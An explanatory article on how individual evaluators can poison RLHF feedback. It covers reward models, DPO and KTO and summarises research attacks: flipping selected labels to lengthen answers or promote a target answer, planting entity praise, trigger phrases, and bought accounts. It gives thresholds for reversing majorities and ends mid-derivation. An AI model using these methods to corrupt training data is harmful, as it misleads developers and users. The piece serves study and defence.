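# How individual evaluators can poison human feedback, and the defences against it

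## How human ratings become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's opinions of its answers. After its initial training, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous ones. Developers therefore show people several answers to the same request, ask which is best, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an answer enters training, whether a paid contractor, a crowdworker or an ordinary user pressing a thumbs-up button. Evaluators poison the feedback when they deliberately submit false judgements to change how the finished model behaves. How much damage one evaluator can do depends on how developers process the judgements and use them in training.

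The usual unit of feedback is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected about 162,000 of these pairs. A crowdworker typed a message to the model, saw two answers, clicked the better one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four pairs. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen answer. Anthropic discarded the pairs with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

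About 118,000 of the pairs concern helpfulness, and the other 44,000 concern harmlessness. For the harmlessness pairs, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful answer, which counted as the worse one in training. A dishonest worker would therefore mark the safe answer as the more harmful one.

This section follows one example from Anthropic's instructions to workers through the process. A cat owner has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Answer *a* recommends a slow, supervised introduction, with a separate retreat for each animal. An honest worker clicks *a* rather than answer *b*, which cites an invented statistic and claims that feeding the two side by side at every meal always works.

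### One pair through the pipeline

Before people can compare answers, a model must be able to write passable ones. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with about 13,000 prompts and a team of 40 contractors. Anthropic instead trained its model to behave as it did when exemplary conversations preceded the prompt. Either method produces a model that can write both of the answers to be compared, *a* and *b*.

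The pair about the pets then goes into the training of a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score predicting how well people will like it. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs one number. To get from clicks to scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

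P(*a* beats *b*) = e^r(*a*) / (e^r(*a*) + e^r(*b*)) = σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters; adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

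−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores *a* at 1.5 and *b* at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers *a* is σ(1), or 73%. If the worker clicks *a*, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the worker falsely clicks *b*, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Each label changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the prediction's error. The honest label has an error of 0.27 and widens the gap, while the false label has an error of 0.73 and narrows it, so the false label's effect is 2.7 times as large. This ratio is e raised to the gap, so it grows as the reward model becomes more confident in the right answer.

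Other labels can limit the effect of a bad one. If ten people judged this pair and eight chose *a*, the loss would be lowest at a predicted 80%, which is a score gap of ln 4, or 1.39. If two of the eight switched to *b*, the best gap would fall to ln 1.5, or 0.41, and *a* would still score higher. But Anthropic had one person judge each pair, so any correction has to come from honest labels on similar pairs.

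The plain formula also makes little allowance for bad evaluators. At a gap of 5, it gives less than a 1% chance that a given evaluator picks the worse answer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips of a learning agent's behaviour. They allowed for bad ratings by assuming that a person errs with some constant probability, however obvious the comparison.

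Next comes policy optimisation, the stage that changes the language model itself. The model writes a fresh answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model).

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Anthropic set the coefficient at 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

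During policy optimisation, the reward model labels the answers, not a person. An attacker can therefore neither choose nor label the answers at this stage, as Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. But the prompts could include text that a worker typed months earlier. Anthropic, for example, reused 137,000 prompts from its preference data, alongside 369,000 that a language model had generated.

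Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit errors in the reward model. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against one and checked its answers with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for optimisation gave higher scores. Those errors were accidental, but the procedure does not distinguish them from errors that an evaluator planted.

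### Training without a reward model, or without pairs

Many developers now leave out the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can learn from preference pairs directly, a method known as DPO. The argument starts from the objective above, reward minus a price for drift. For a given prompt and a given reward r, the language model that does best on it assigns each answer y the probability

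p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p₀ is the starting model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z is hopeless in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels, and the loss becomes

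−log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] ).

The model's own probabilities now replace the reward scores. At the start p equals p₀, both logarithms are zero, and the predicted chance is 50% for every pair, so a false label initially has the same weight in training as an honest one. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of answer *a* and halved that of *b*. The gap is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.14, which predicts a preference for *a* of only 53%. To reach the 73% of the earlier example, the odds of *a* against *b* would have to grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Small changes can produce this factor because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its word fragments, so changing each of a hundred fragments slightly is enough.

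DPO trains the language model directly on the answers the evaluator compared. The evaluator's label raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. In the longer pipeline, a label affects the language model only through a reward model's scores for newly written answers.

Both methods need two answers to the same prompt, and a user who presses thumbs-up has seen one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *KTO*, learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. *SLIME* (2026) writes out its loss separately for the two cases:

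- thumbs-up: λ₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- thumbs-down: λ₂ × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here r is log(p/p₀), which measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began, and z₀ is a reference point that reflects how far the model has drifted overall. A thumbs-up raises the answer's probability relative to that reference point, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let a developer compensate when one kind of rating is much rarer than the other. In their own experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO performed as well as or better than pair-based methods.

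KTO treats surprising labels differently from Bradley-Terry. Its loss is steepest where r is close to z₀ and flattens on both sides, so a thumbs-down on an answer that training has already made much more likely changes the model little. Early in training, when the model has barely changed, every rating has nearly its full effect.

### Who the evaluators are and what each controls

An evaluator might control the prompt, the label, the text of the answers, or some combination of these. OpenAI's 2022 project split this control between customers and contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out its models on a test page, with a cap of 200 prompts per user. The 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, ranked the answers. A customer could therefore add text to the training prompts but couldn't decide which answer ranked highest.

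OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, according to leaked documents that Cox (2026) reported on in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. They pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of generated answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The other source of ratings is users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, note that companies often rely on feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically retrain their models on it. A user both writes the prompt and rates the model's answer, and a cunning prompt can do a lot to steer that answer.

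AI systems now do some of the rating. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness.

| Evaluator | Prompt | Answer text | Label | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers, 2022 | Writes it | Mostly no; some could edit an answer | Yes | Bai and colleagues |
| OpenAI contractors, 2022 | Writes some | Only in supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Ouyang and colleagues |
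| OpenAI test-page customers, 2022 | Writes most | No | No | Ouyang and colleagues |
| ChatGPT reviewers, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Cox |
| Users giving thumbs-up or down | Writes it | Only by steering the model | Yes | Hillel and colleagues |

The edits in the first row were a late addition. Freelancers from the hiring site Upwork could rewrite one of the two answers, and Anthropic recorded the rewrite as better than the original without further judgement. Such edits made up less than 10% of the last batch of data, but for those pairs one person supplied the prompt, the preferred answer and the label.

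Most of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for piecework. When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data collected by then, an average of 4% each. Researchers who later simulated attacks on the same data tried poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%, so one prolific worker's share falls well within that range.

Anthropic spot-checked those workers' writing rather than selecting them for the accuracy of their labels, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. It banned a small number whose data were very poor and otherwise relied on the crowd's collective judgement. Bai and colleagues later reviewed about 320 comparisons and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of them, where chance would give 50%. They suspected that the sample was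 poor, since their reward models did worse on it than on the full test set.

Even in careful projects, people often disagree about which output is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, estimated that workers and researchers agreed 73% of the time on which of two summaries was better. On the items where they could check, taking the majority label of three workers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussion.

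Anthropic considered the standard checks of gold questions (items with a known right answer, mixed into the work) and redundancy (having several people judge the same item), but they suited open-ended conversation poorly. When workers reviewed one another's choices, those who discussed difficult subjects got low agreement scores for that reason alone. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, a simpler precaution that Anthropic had not tried.

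If an honest worker agrees with researchers only 63% of the time, a worker who inverts a small share of their choices is hard to detect. One who inverted every choice would agree 37% of the time, and researchers would notice quickly. One who inverted a tenth of them would agree about 60% of the time, and a researcher would have to recheck well over a thousand of that worker's comparisons to reliably distinguish this from 63%.

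## Malicious, careless and dissenting evaluators

When a researcher disagrees with a label, the click alone does not reveal the reason for it. The evaluator may have wanted to damage the model, may not have read the answers, or may have read both closely and come to a different view. Developers would want to treat these people differently, so the definitions matter:

- A malicious evaluator submits a judgement they do not hold, in order to change the trained model. Their false judgements are poisoned labels.
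- A careless evaluator submits a judgement without making the effort to form one. They want to finish the task and have no plans for the model.
- A dissenting evaluator reports an honest judgement that most other evaluators, or the developer, do not share.

A judgement is honest here if it truthfully answers the question the developer asked. For instance, OpenAI's contractors check whether ChatGPT's answers are too flattering. A contractor who enjoys flattery but marks it down as instructed is judging honestly.

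*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into two types, noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and developers can generally resolve it by fixing the mistake or clarifying the task. Signal comes from tasks that require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and developers should record and analyse it. A poisoned label fits neither type, since it isn't a mistake and doesn't report anyone's belief.

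### Sabotage, shortcuts and spam

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, quotes an anonymous contractor who has trained models for various AI companies and describes sabotaging this work. The contractor sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose and at other times clicked at random without paying attention. They doubted that it mattered, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes", they said (quoted in part in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*).

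This is one person's anonymous account, and outsiders cannot check how many of the bad labels were used in training. But it shows that the definitions fit labels better than people. The contractor wanted to harm the models in both cases, yet the random clicks look exactly like a bored evaluator's.

Cox also spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people each. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", partly because other contractors review the work for signs of AI use. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this work, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used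 AI to complete a task.

A contractor who lets a chatbot answer to save time is careless by the definition above. The chatbot may well produce a sensible label, but it isn't the human judgement that the developer paid for. Carol, one of several workers whose testimony to New Scientist appears in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, is harder to classify. She began by using a chatbot to check her work for breaches of the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. Later she found it easier to run everything through one. At first she was taking more care than the job required, and she still decided what to submit. She became careless when she let the chatbot's output replace her own judgement. A contractor who picked a chatbot for its political slant, hoping to pass the slant on to the new model, would be malicious.

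Employers cause some carelessness by giving evaluators too little time. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, a US trade union, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Rushed and lazy evaluators may produce the same labels, but more time would improve only the rushed evaluators' work.

Some evaluators submit careless work because they only want the pay. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on Scale AI, a data-labelling company that used to work for Google. According to internal documents, spam flooded a programme that was supposed to have subject experts train Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text. A former manager told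 Inc. that nobody verified contributors' degrees, and that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location.

Scale AI disputes the story. A spokesperson told Inc. that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers, so the reporting does not establish how much spam, if any, entered Google's training data. The documents also mostly describe text that contributors wrote, not choices between two answers. They are good evidence that large numbers of people will submit worthless work for money, but they don't show how often labels are false.

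An activist who labels by conviction could be dissenting or malicious. Suppose one answer advises a user on choosing a dog breeder and the other recommends adopting from a shelter. An animal-welfare campaigner who thinks the shelter answer is better advice gives an honest label by clicking it, even if they also hope the model will learn from it, as any conscientious evaluator does. If the campaigner thinks the breeder answer serves this user better but clicks the shelter answer to steer future owners away from breeders, the label is poisoned, however good the cause, although the recorded click is the same.

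Fifty sincere campaigners who join the same project could together move the model as far as an attacker would, even though none of their labels is poisoned. Screening for dishonesty would not detect them, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to look at how it recruits evaluators.

Other evaluators try hard but have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what a person wants, to genuine preferences. They note that decades of behavioural research show people constructing preferences on the spot from cues in their surroundings. A developer looking for genuine preferences learns little more from these evaluators' labels than from random clicks.

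### Random errors and errors that point one way

The pair about the dog and the cat shows what random errors do. Suppose that an honest evaluator prefers the careful answer *a* with probability p = 0.7, and that a share e of all labels then flips at random. A recorded vote for *a* can arise in two ways. Either the evaluator preferred *a* and the label did not flip, with probability p(1 − e), or the evaluator preferred *b* and the label flipped, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding these gives

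observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows the effect more clearly:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies *a*'s lead by 1 − 2e. If a tenth of the labels flip, the 70% preference for *a* becomes 66%, and if a quarter flip, it becomes 60%. *a* stays ahead as long as e is below one half, at which point the result is 50% whatever people wanted.

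Clicking at random does half as much harm as reversing every choice, because a random click matches the evaluator's own preference half the time. If random clickers supply a fifth of the labels, e is a tenth. Random clicking alone can therefore never reverse a preference, even if nearly everyone does it, but it does make the preference harder to measure. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is ahead grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead, so if the preferred answer's share falls from 70% to 60%, the developer needs about four times as many. A developer who knew e could recover the original preference by solving the formula for p.

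All of this relies on errors being random, but many careless errors are not. An evaluator who always clicks the answer on the left votes randomly if the interface shuffles the positions. But if *b* is the longer answer, every evaluator who always clicks the longer one votes for *b*, wherever it appears.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many evaluators can make similar mistakes. For example, people who have to select text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or insubstantial answers. Evaluators also have a reason to cut corners, since companies often pay them per item.

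Shared chatbots could produce the same effect. If 30 of 100 equally active evaluators secretly use the same chatbot, and it picks *b*, the observed preference for *a* is 0.7 × 70% = 49%, and *b* moves ahead. If the chatbot picks *a*, the observed preference for *a* rises to 79%. The 30 evaluators don't need to know each other or care about the outcome, because they all submit the same chatbot's choice.

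Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence in two sets of human feedback data that inconsistent evaluators' errors leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly weaken majorities, though they could reverse close ones in small samples. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, because the filter also changed who was voting. Still, a shift this large is a good reason to doubt that careless labels cancel out.

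### Honest disagreement in the same data

The formula assumes that errors obscure a true preference p. When evaluators dissent, p may not match any individual's preference. A 70% preference for *a* could mean that every evaluator finds the pair difficult and would pick *a* seven times out of ten, or that 70 evaluators in 100 always prefer *a* and the other 30 always prefer *b*. With one label from each person, the data look the same in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry loss leads to the same score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

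Standard training does not test for the difference, because it fits a single reward model to everyone's pooled judgements, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out. The judgements of the 30 people with a settled view then look like mistakes. *Open Problems* also criticises treating differences between evaluators as noise, because the majority view then prevails, possibly to the disadvantage of under-represented groups.

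These differences can be large. *Hidden Consensus* cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. Experts differ too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' ratings in safety testing of AI for mental health and traced their disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

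Recording which evaluator gave each label can help a developer tell dissenting evaluators from random clickers, because a dissenter consistently chooses the same kind of answer over many similar pairs. But a malicious evaluator with a fixed goal is consistent too. If both always vote for *b*, one out of conviction and the other to corrupt the model, their records on those pairs are identical.

### One saboteur among a hundred

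The contractor's doubt can now be put in numbers. Suppose that 100 evaluators each supply the same number of labels, and that 99 of them honestly prefer *a* 70% of the time. The hundredth has the same tastes but always clicks the answer they judge worse, and so votes for *a* only 30% of the time. The observed preference is

0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 30% = 69.6%.

With 500 evaluators it would be 69.9%. If the saboteur's labels are spread evenly across the data, the contractor is right that one person hardly matters.

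The result changes if the saboteur works mostly on one subject. Say each of the 100 evaluators supplies 1,000 labels, for a total of 100,000, and only 1,667 of those labels concern introducing pets to each other. A saboteur who spends all 1,000 on this subject supplies 60% of its labels, though their share of the whole dataset is still 1%. The observed preference on the subject becomes

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%,

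and *b* is now ahead.

The table gives the observed preference for *a* when different kinds of evaluators supply a given share of the labels on a subject. Everyone else honestly prefers *a* 70% of the time.

| Share of the subject's labels | Clicks at random | Picks the answer they judge worse | Always picks *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| 10% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 30% | 64% | 58% | 49% |
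| 60% | 58% | 46% | 28% |

The last column covers anyone who votes for *b* every time, whether from malice, conviction or a lazy rule such as picking the longer answer. These evaluators need a smaller share of the labels than saboteurs who reverse their own judgement, because such saboteurs vote for *a* whenever they prefer *b*. If a proportion p of honest votes favour *a*, evaluators who always pick *b* need a share above 1 − 1/(2p) to reverse the majority. For a 70% preference this is about 29%, so 1,000 labels can reverse the majority on a subject with almost 3,500 in total. For a 55% preference it is only about 9%, or 1,000 labels out of nearly 11,000. Subjects on which honest people are almost evenly split are the easiest to reverse.

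A saboteur who reverses the majority preference affects the language model far more than one who only slightly weakens it. The best score gap is 0.85 with no saboteur (a 70% preference for *a*), 0.83 with one spread evenly (69.6%) and −0.16 with one concentrated on the subject (46%). Under the previous section's formula for the optimal language model, training multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by e raised to the gap divided by β. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 4,800 with no saboteur and by about 4,000 with one spread evenly. With the saboteur concentrated on the subject, they fall to about a fifth of what they were before training. These values are for the theoretical optimum, and real training may stop well short of them.

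The hundreds of other people in the contractor's account protect the model only where they judge similar answers. Evaluators who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did and ordinary users do, can choose the subject, including one that few others judge. A developer can take away much of this control by assigning tasks at random and limiting how many each evaluator can do on one subject.

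Limits on each account fail if one person can hold several. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts for data work, including accounts on Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and on the research platform Prolific. A buyer of ten accounts would look like ten evaluators to the developer. Buyers seem to want access to better-paid work rather than a chance to sabotage, but a saboteur could use the same market.

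The calculation assumes that the reward model learns each subject separately. In practice, what the model learns about one subject affects its scores on others, so honest labels on introducing a new baby to a dog might partly correct poisoned labels on introducing a cat. Experiments are needed to measure how much this protects a subject. An attacker can weaken the protection by choosing a subject unlike anything honest evaluators discuss. The extreme case is a trigger, a phrase that switches on a hidden behaviour. If the attacker invents the phrase, honest evaluators are unlikely to type it, so the attacker will probably supply every label on the prompts that contain it.

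## Attacks that reverse selected comparisons

An attacker who plants no trigger can change how the model answers everyone, but has to outweigh honest labels on the same kinds of prompt. Flipping labels at random works poorly because it shrinks the majority's lead without reversing it. Researchers have therefore simulated attackers who pick the comparisons that push the model hardest towards one behaviour, such as longer answers or praise for a company. Some flip labels that honest people gave, and others add their own pairs.

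In each experiment, researchers took a finished public dataset, changed part of it and retrained a model. An evaluator has much less choice, because they see only the pairs the developer gives them, one after another, and usually don't know how anyone else voted. A result from these experiments applies to a single evaluator only if that person could have made the same changes under these limits.

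### Making answers longer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, set out to make a model's answers longer without making them noticeably more harmful. Companies commonly charge for language models by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so longer answers cost users more. The simulated attacker can read the whole dataset and flip 5% of its labels. Their method, RankPoison, selects those labels in three steps:

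1. Find the pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one. Flipping any of these rewards length.
2. Score both answers with a reward model trained on clean data, and keep the pairs with the smallest gap between the scores, up to a quarter of the training data.
3. From what remains, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length.

The second step protects the safety training by excluding pairs with a large score gap from flipping. If the clean reward model scores the chosen answer higher by Δ, flipping the label raises the loss on that pair by exactly Δ, because −log σ(−Δ) + log σ(Δ) = Δ. A refusal paired with working bomb instructions is excluded because its gap is large. Two refusals of different lengths have a small gap, so they remain available to flip, and flipping them trains the reward model to score longer refusals higher.

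Wang and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of about 330,000 pairs, using the labels that mark which answer was less harmful. They trained a reward model and then a language model with PPO, both starting from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. For comparison, they also flipped 5% of the labels, chosen at random from only the pairs from the first step.

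| | Clean labels | Random choice among step 1 pairs | RankPoison | RankPoison without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 116.1 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% | 82.4% |
| Answers that a moderation model rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

RankPoison lengthened answers about twice as much as random selection did, and it harmed safety less. The damage was still visible, because harmful answers rose by a third. But a developer would normally have no clean model for comparison, and some of the usual checks would show nothing wrong. The poisoned reward model picked the safer answer in 69.0% of test pairs, against 69.9% for the clean one. The clean reward model also gave the poisoned language model's answers a slightly higher average score than the clean language model's.

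The method also worked for a more trivial goal, increasing the use of exclamation marks. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more of them, their measure of how often the marks appeared rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The method beat random selection at poisoning rates of 3% and above, but not at 1%.

The obstacle for a single evaluator is access to the full dataset, which the attack assumes and which Wang and colleagues list among their limitations. The attack needs the best-suited five per cent of all 330,000 pairs, or about 16,500. An evaluator who received a random twentieth of the data would see only about 825 of these, and other people would label the rest. Lacking a clean reward model would not stop the evaluator, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a public moderation model, and a person can often see that two answers are equally safe.

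The experiment is a much better match for an attacker who can edit the data after collection. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers such an attacker, a malicious platform for RLHF training. The platform selects the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses all or some of their labels, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences on that topic.

### Promoting or demoting one answer

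Other attackers care about a particular answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied attackers who want a Bradley-Terry reward model to score a target answer above all others (promotion) or below them (demotion). The attacker can flip at most B labels and cannot change the text of any answer. For promotion, they choose the flips to maximise

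Pr( R(target) ≥ R(x) ),

where R is the reward model that results from training on the altered labels and x is another answer drawn at random. A success rate of 100% means that no other answer scores higher than the target.

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which comparisons to flip. One uses calculus to estimate how a slight change in each label would alter the trained model, and through it the target's score relative to the average. The attacker then flips the B labels with the largest effect. This requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every model parameter, which is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters.

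The simpler way is to rank pairs by resemblance to the target answer. The attacker reverses the B pairs whose losing answer is most like the target to promote it, or those whose winning answer is most like it to demote it. Wu and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing either the model's internal representations of two answers or their scores under a clean reward model.

They applied this simpler method to a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, again with LLaMA-7B. They made the task as hard as possible by promoting the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. Flipping about 90 labels (0.3%) was enough for 100% success in both cases and hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on test data.

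The effect also carried over to the language model. The clean language model chose a randomly picked target answer less than 1% of the time. After RLHF, the model chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

There are good reasons not to treat the 0.3% figure as typical. It comes from a single run because training a language model is expensive, whereas Wu and colleagues repeated their other experiments five times. They also explain that this dataset contains a limited range of prompts and answers, with many repeats. An attacker who flips the labels on dozens of near-copies of the target leaves few honest labels on that content, much like the saboteur in the previous section who worked on a single subject.

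Other data were harder to attack. In a simulation of a hopping robot, promotion succeeded about 60% of the time with 5% of the labels flipped. In two other robot simulations, its success rate barely passed 50% with 10% flipped. With Amazon product ratings, flipping 1% of the labels gave a success rate of 60–70%, and flipping 5% gave 100%.

One worker could easily submit 90 labels, and could spot by eye which ones to reverse, since they are the pairs in which something like the target is losing. Getting those 90 pairs is harder. If a developer divided the 30,000 pairs at random among 100 evaluators, each would receive about one of the 90. Wu and colleagues suggest several ways for one attacker to control the votes of many evaluators, including fake accounts, bribing other annotators and malware that submits votes from someone else's device.

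They also tested attackers who could see only part of the data, and the success rate fell fairly slowly as that part shrank, which is some evidence that an attacker doesn't need full access. But these tests used simulated robots and Atari games, not language models, and an attacker who sees half of a dataset can still choose from far more pairs than a typical evaluator labels.

### Praising or criticising a named entity

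Flipping labels can only favour text already in the dataset. If none of the answers praises Coca-Cola, no choice of flips will directly reward such praise. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add new pairs and write the answers in them, to make a model mention a named entity with a chosen sentiment. The six entities were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell, each with a positive and a negative version.

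To produce the text, they took good answers from the dataset and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, write similar ones that mentioned the entity. They then built three kinds of pair, here with praise for Coca-Cola as the goal:

- An answer that praises Coca-Cola beats an ordinary bad answer.
- An answer that praises Coca-Cola beats one that criticises it.
- An ordinary bad answer beats one that criticises Coca-Cola.

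The last two teach the reward model that the sentiment matters as well as the name. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in a helpfulness subset of Anthropic's data (4.6%), and 3,500 to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (1%), which takes its preferences from Reddit votes. They also added the desired answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, and these answers made up 2.3% and 5.1% of the examples respectively.

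On Anthropic's data, a clean reward model preferred the planted answer to the original good answer in 22% of comparisons on average, while a poisoned one did so in 88%. On the Reddit data, the rates were 65% and 90%. The poisoned pairs never included this comparison, because the attacker had matched planted answers only against worse ones. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that number would not notice the attack.

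For the last stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of entity, sentiment and dataset. They counted the attack as successful if wanted mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of test prompts.

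Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 positive cases, the model praised the entity on at least 95% of test prompts, whatever the user had asked. In five of the negative cases, it criticised the entity on only around 3% of prompts or fewer. However, anyone who used a model that praised the entity so often would notice within a few minutes.

The answers planted in supervised fine-tuning mattered because best-of-N can only select from what the language model writes. A reward model that gives high scores to mentions of Coca-Cola has no effect if none of the 32 answers mentions it. The attack succeeded in every case where the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target entity in the way the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for entities that a clean model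 already mentions about that often.

An evaluator who only clicks on answers therefore couldn't carry out this attack. Of the workers described earlier, the Upwork freelancers whose rewritten answers Anthropic recorded as better than the originals come closest to being able to. One of them could have slipped praise for a company into their rewrites, but they would have had to write a great many, and the developer would also have had to use the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning. Someone who publishes a preference dataset for others to download could do everything the attack requires. With the Reddit data, an attacker could also try posting the answers and collecting votes for them.

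### Why a few chosen flips beat many random ones

A reward model with only two features is enough to show why selection matters. Suppose it scores an answer as

r = w₁ × length + w₂ × safety,

where one unit of length is 50 words, and that it learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from 1,000 pairs:

- In 600 pairs, the answers are equally long and one is safer by one unit. Evaluators chose the safer answer in 480 of them.
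- In 360 pairs, the answers are equally safe and one is longer by one unit. Evaluators chose the shorter answer in 198 of them.
- In 40 pairs, the answers are equally safe and one is longer by five units. Evaluators chose the shorter answer in 29 of them.

Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives w₁ = −0.20 and w₂ = 1.39, so the reward model mildly favours short answers and strongly favours safe ones. The attacker wants to reverse the first preference and leave the second unchanged.

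At the weights that minimise the loss, the following holds for each feature:

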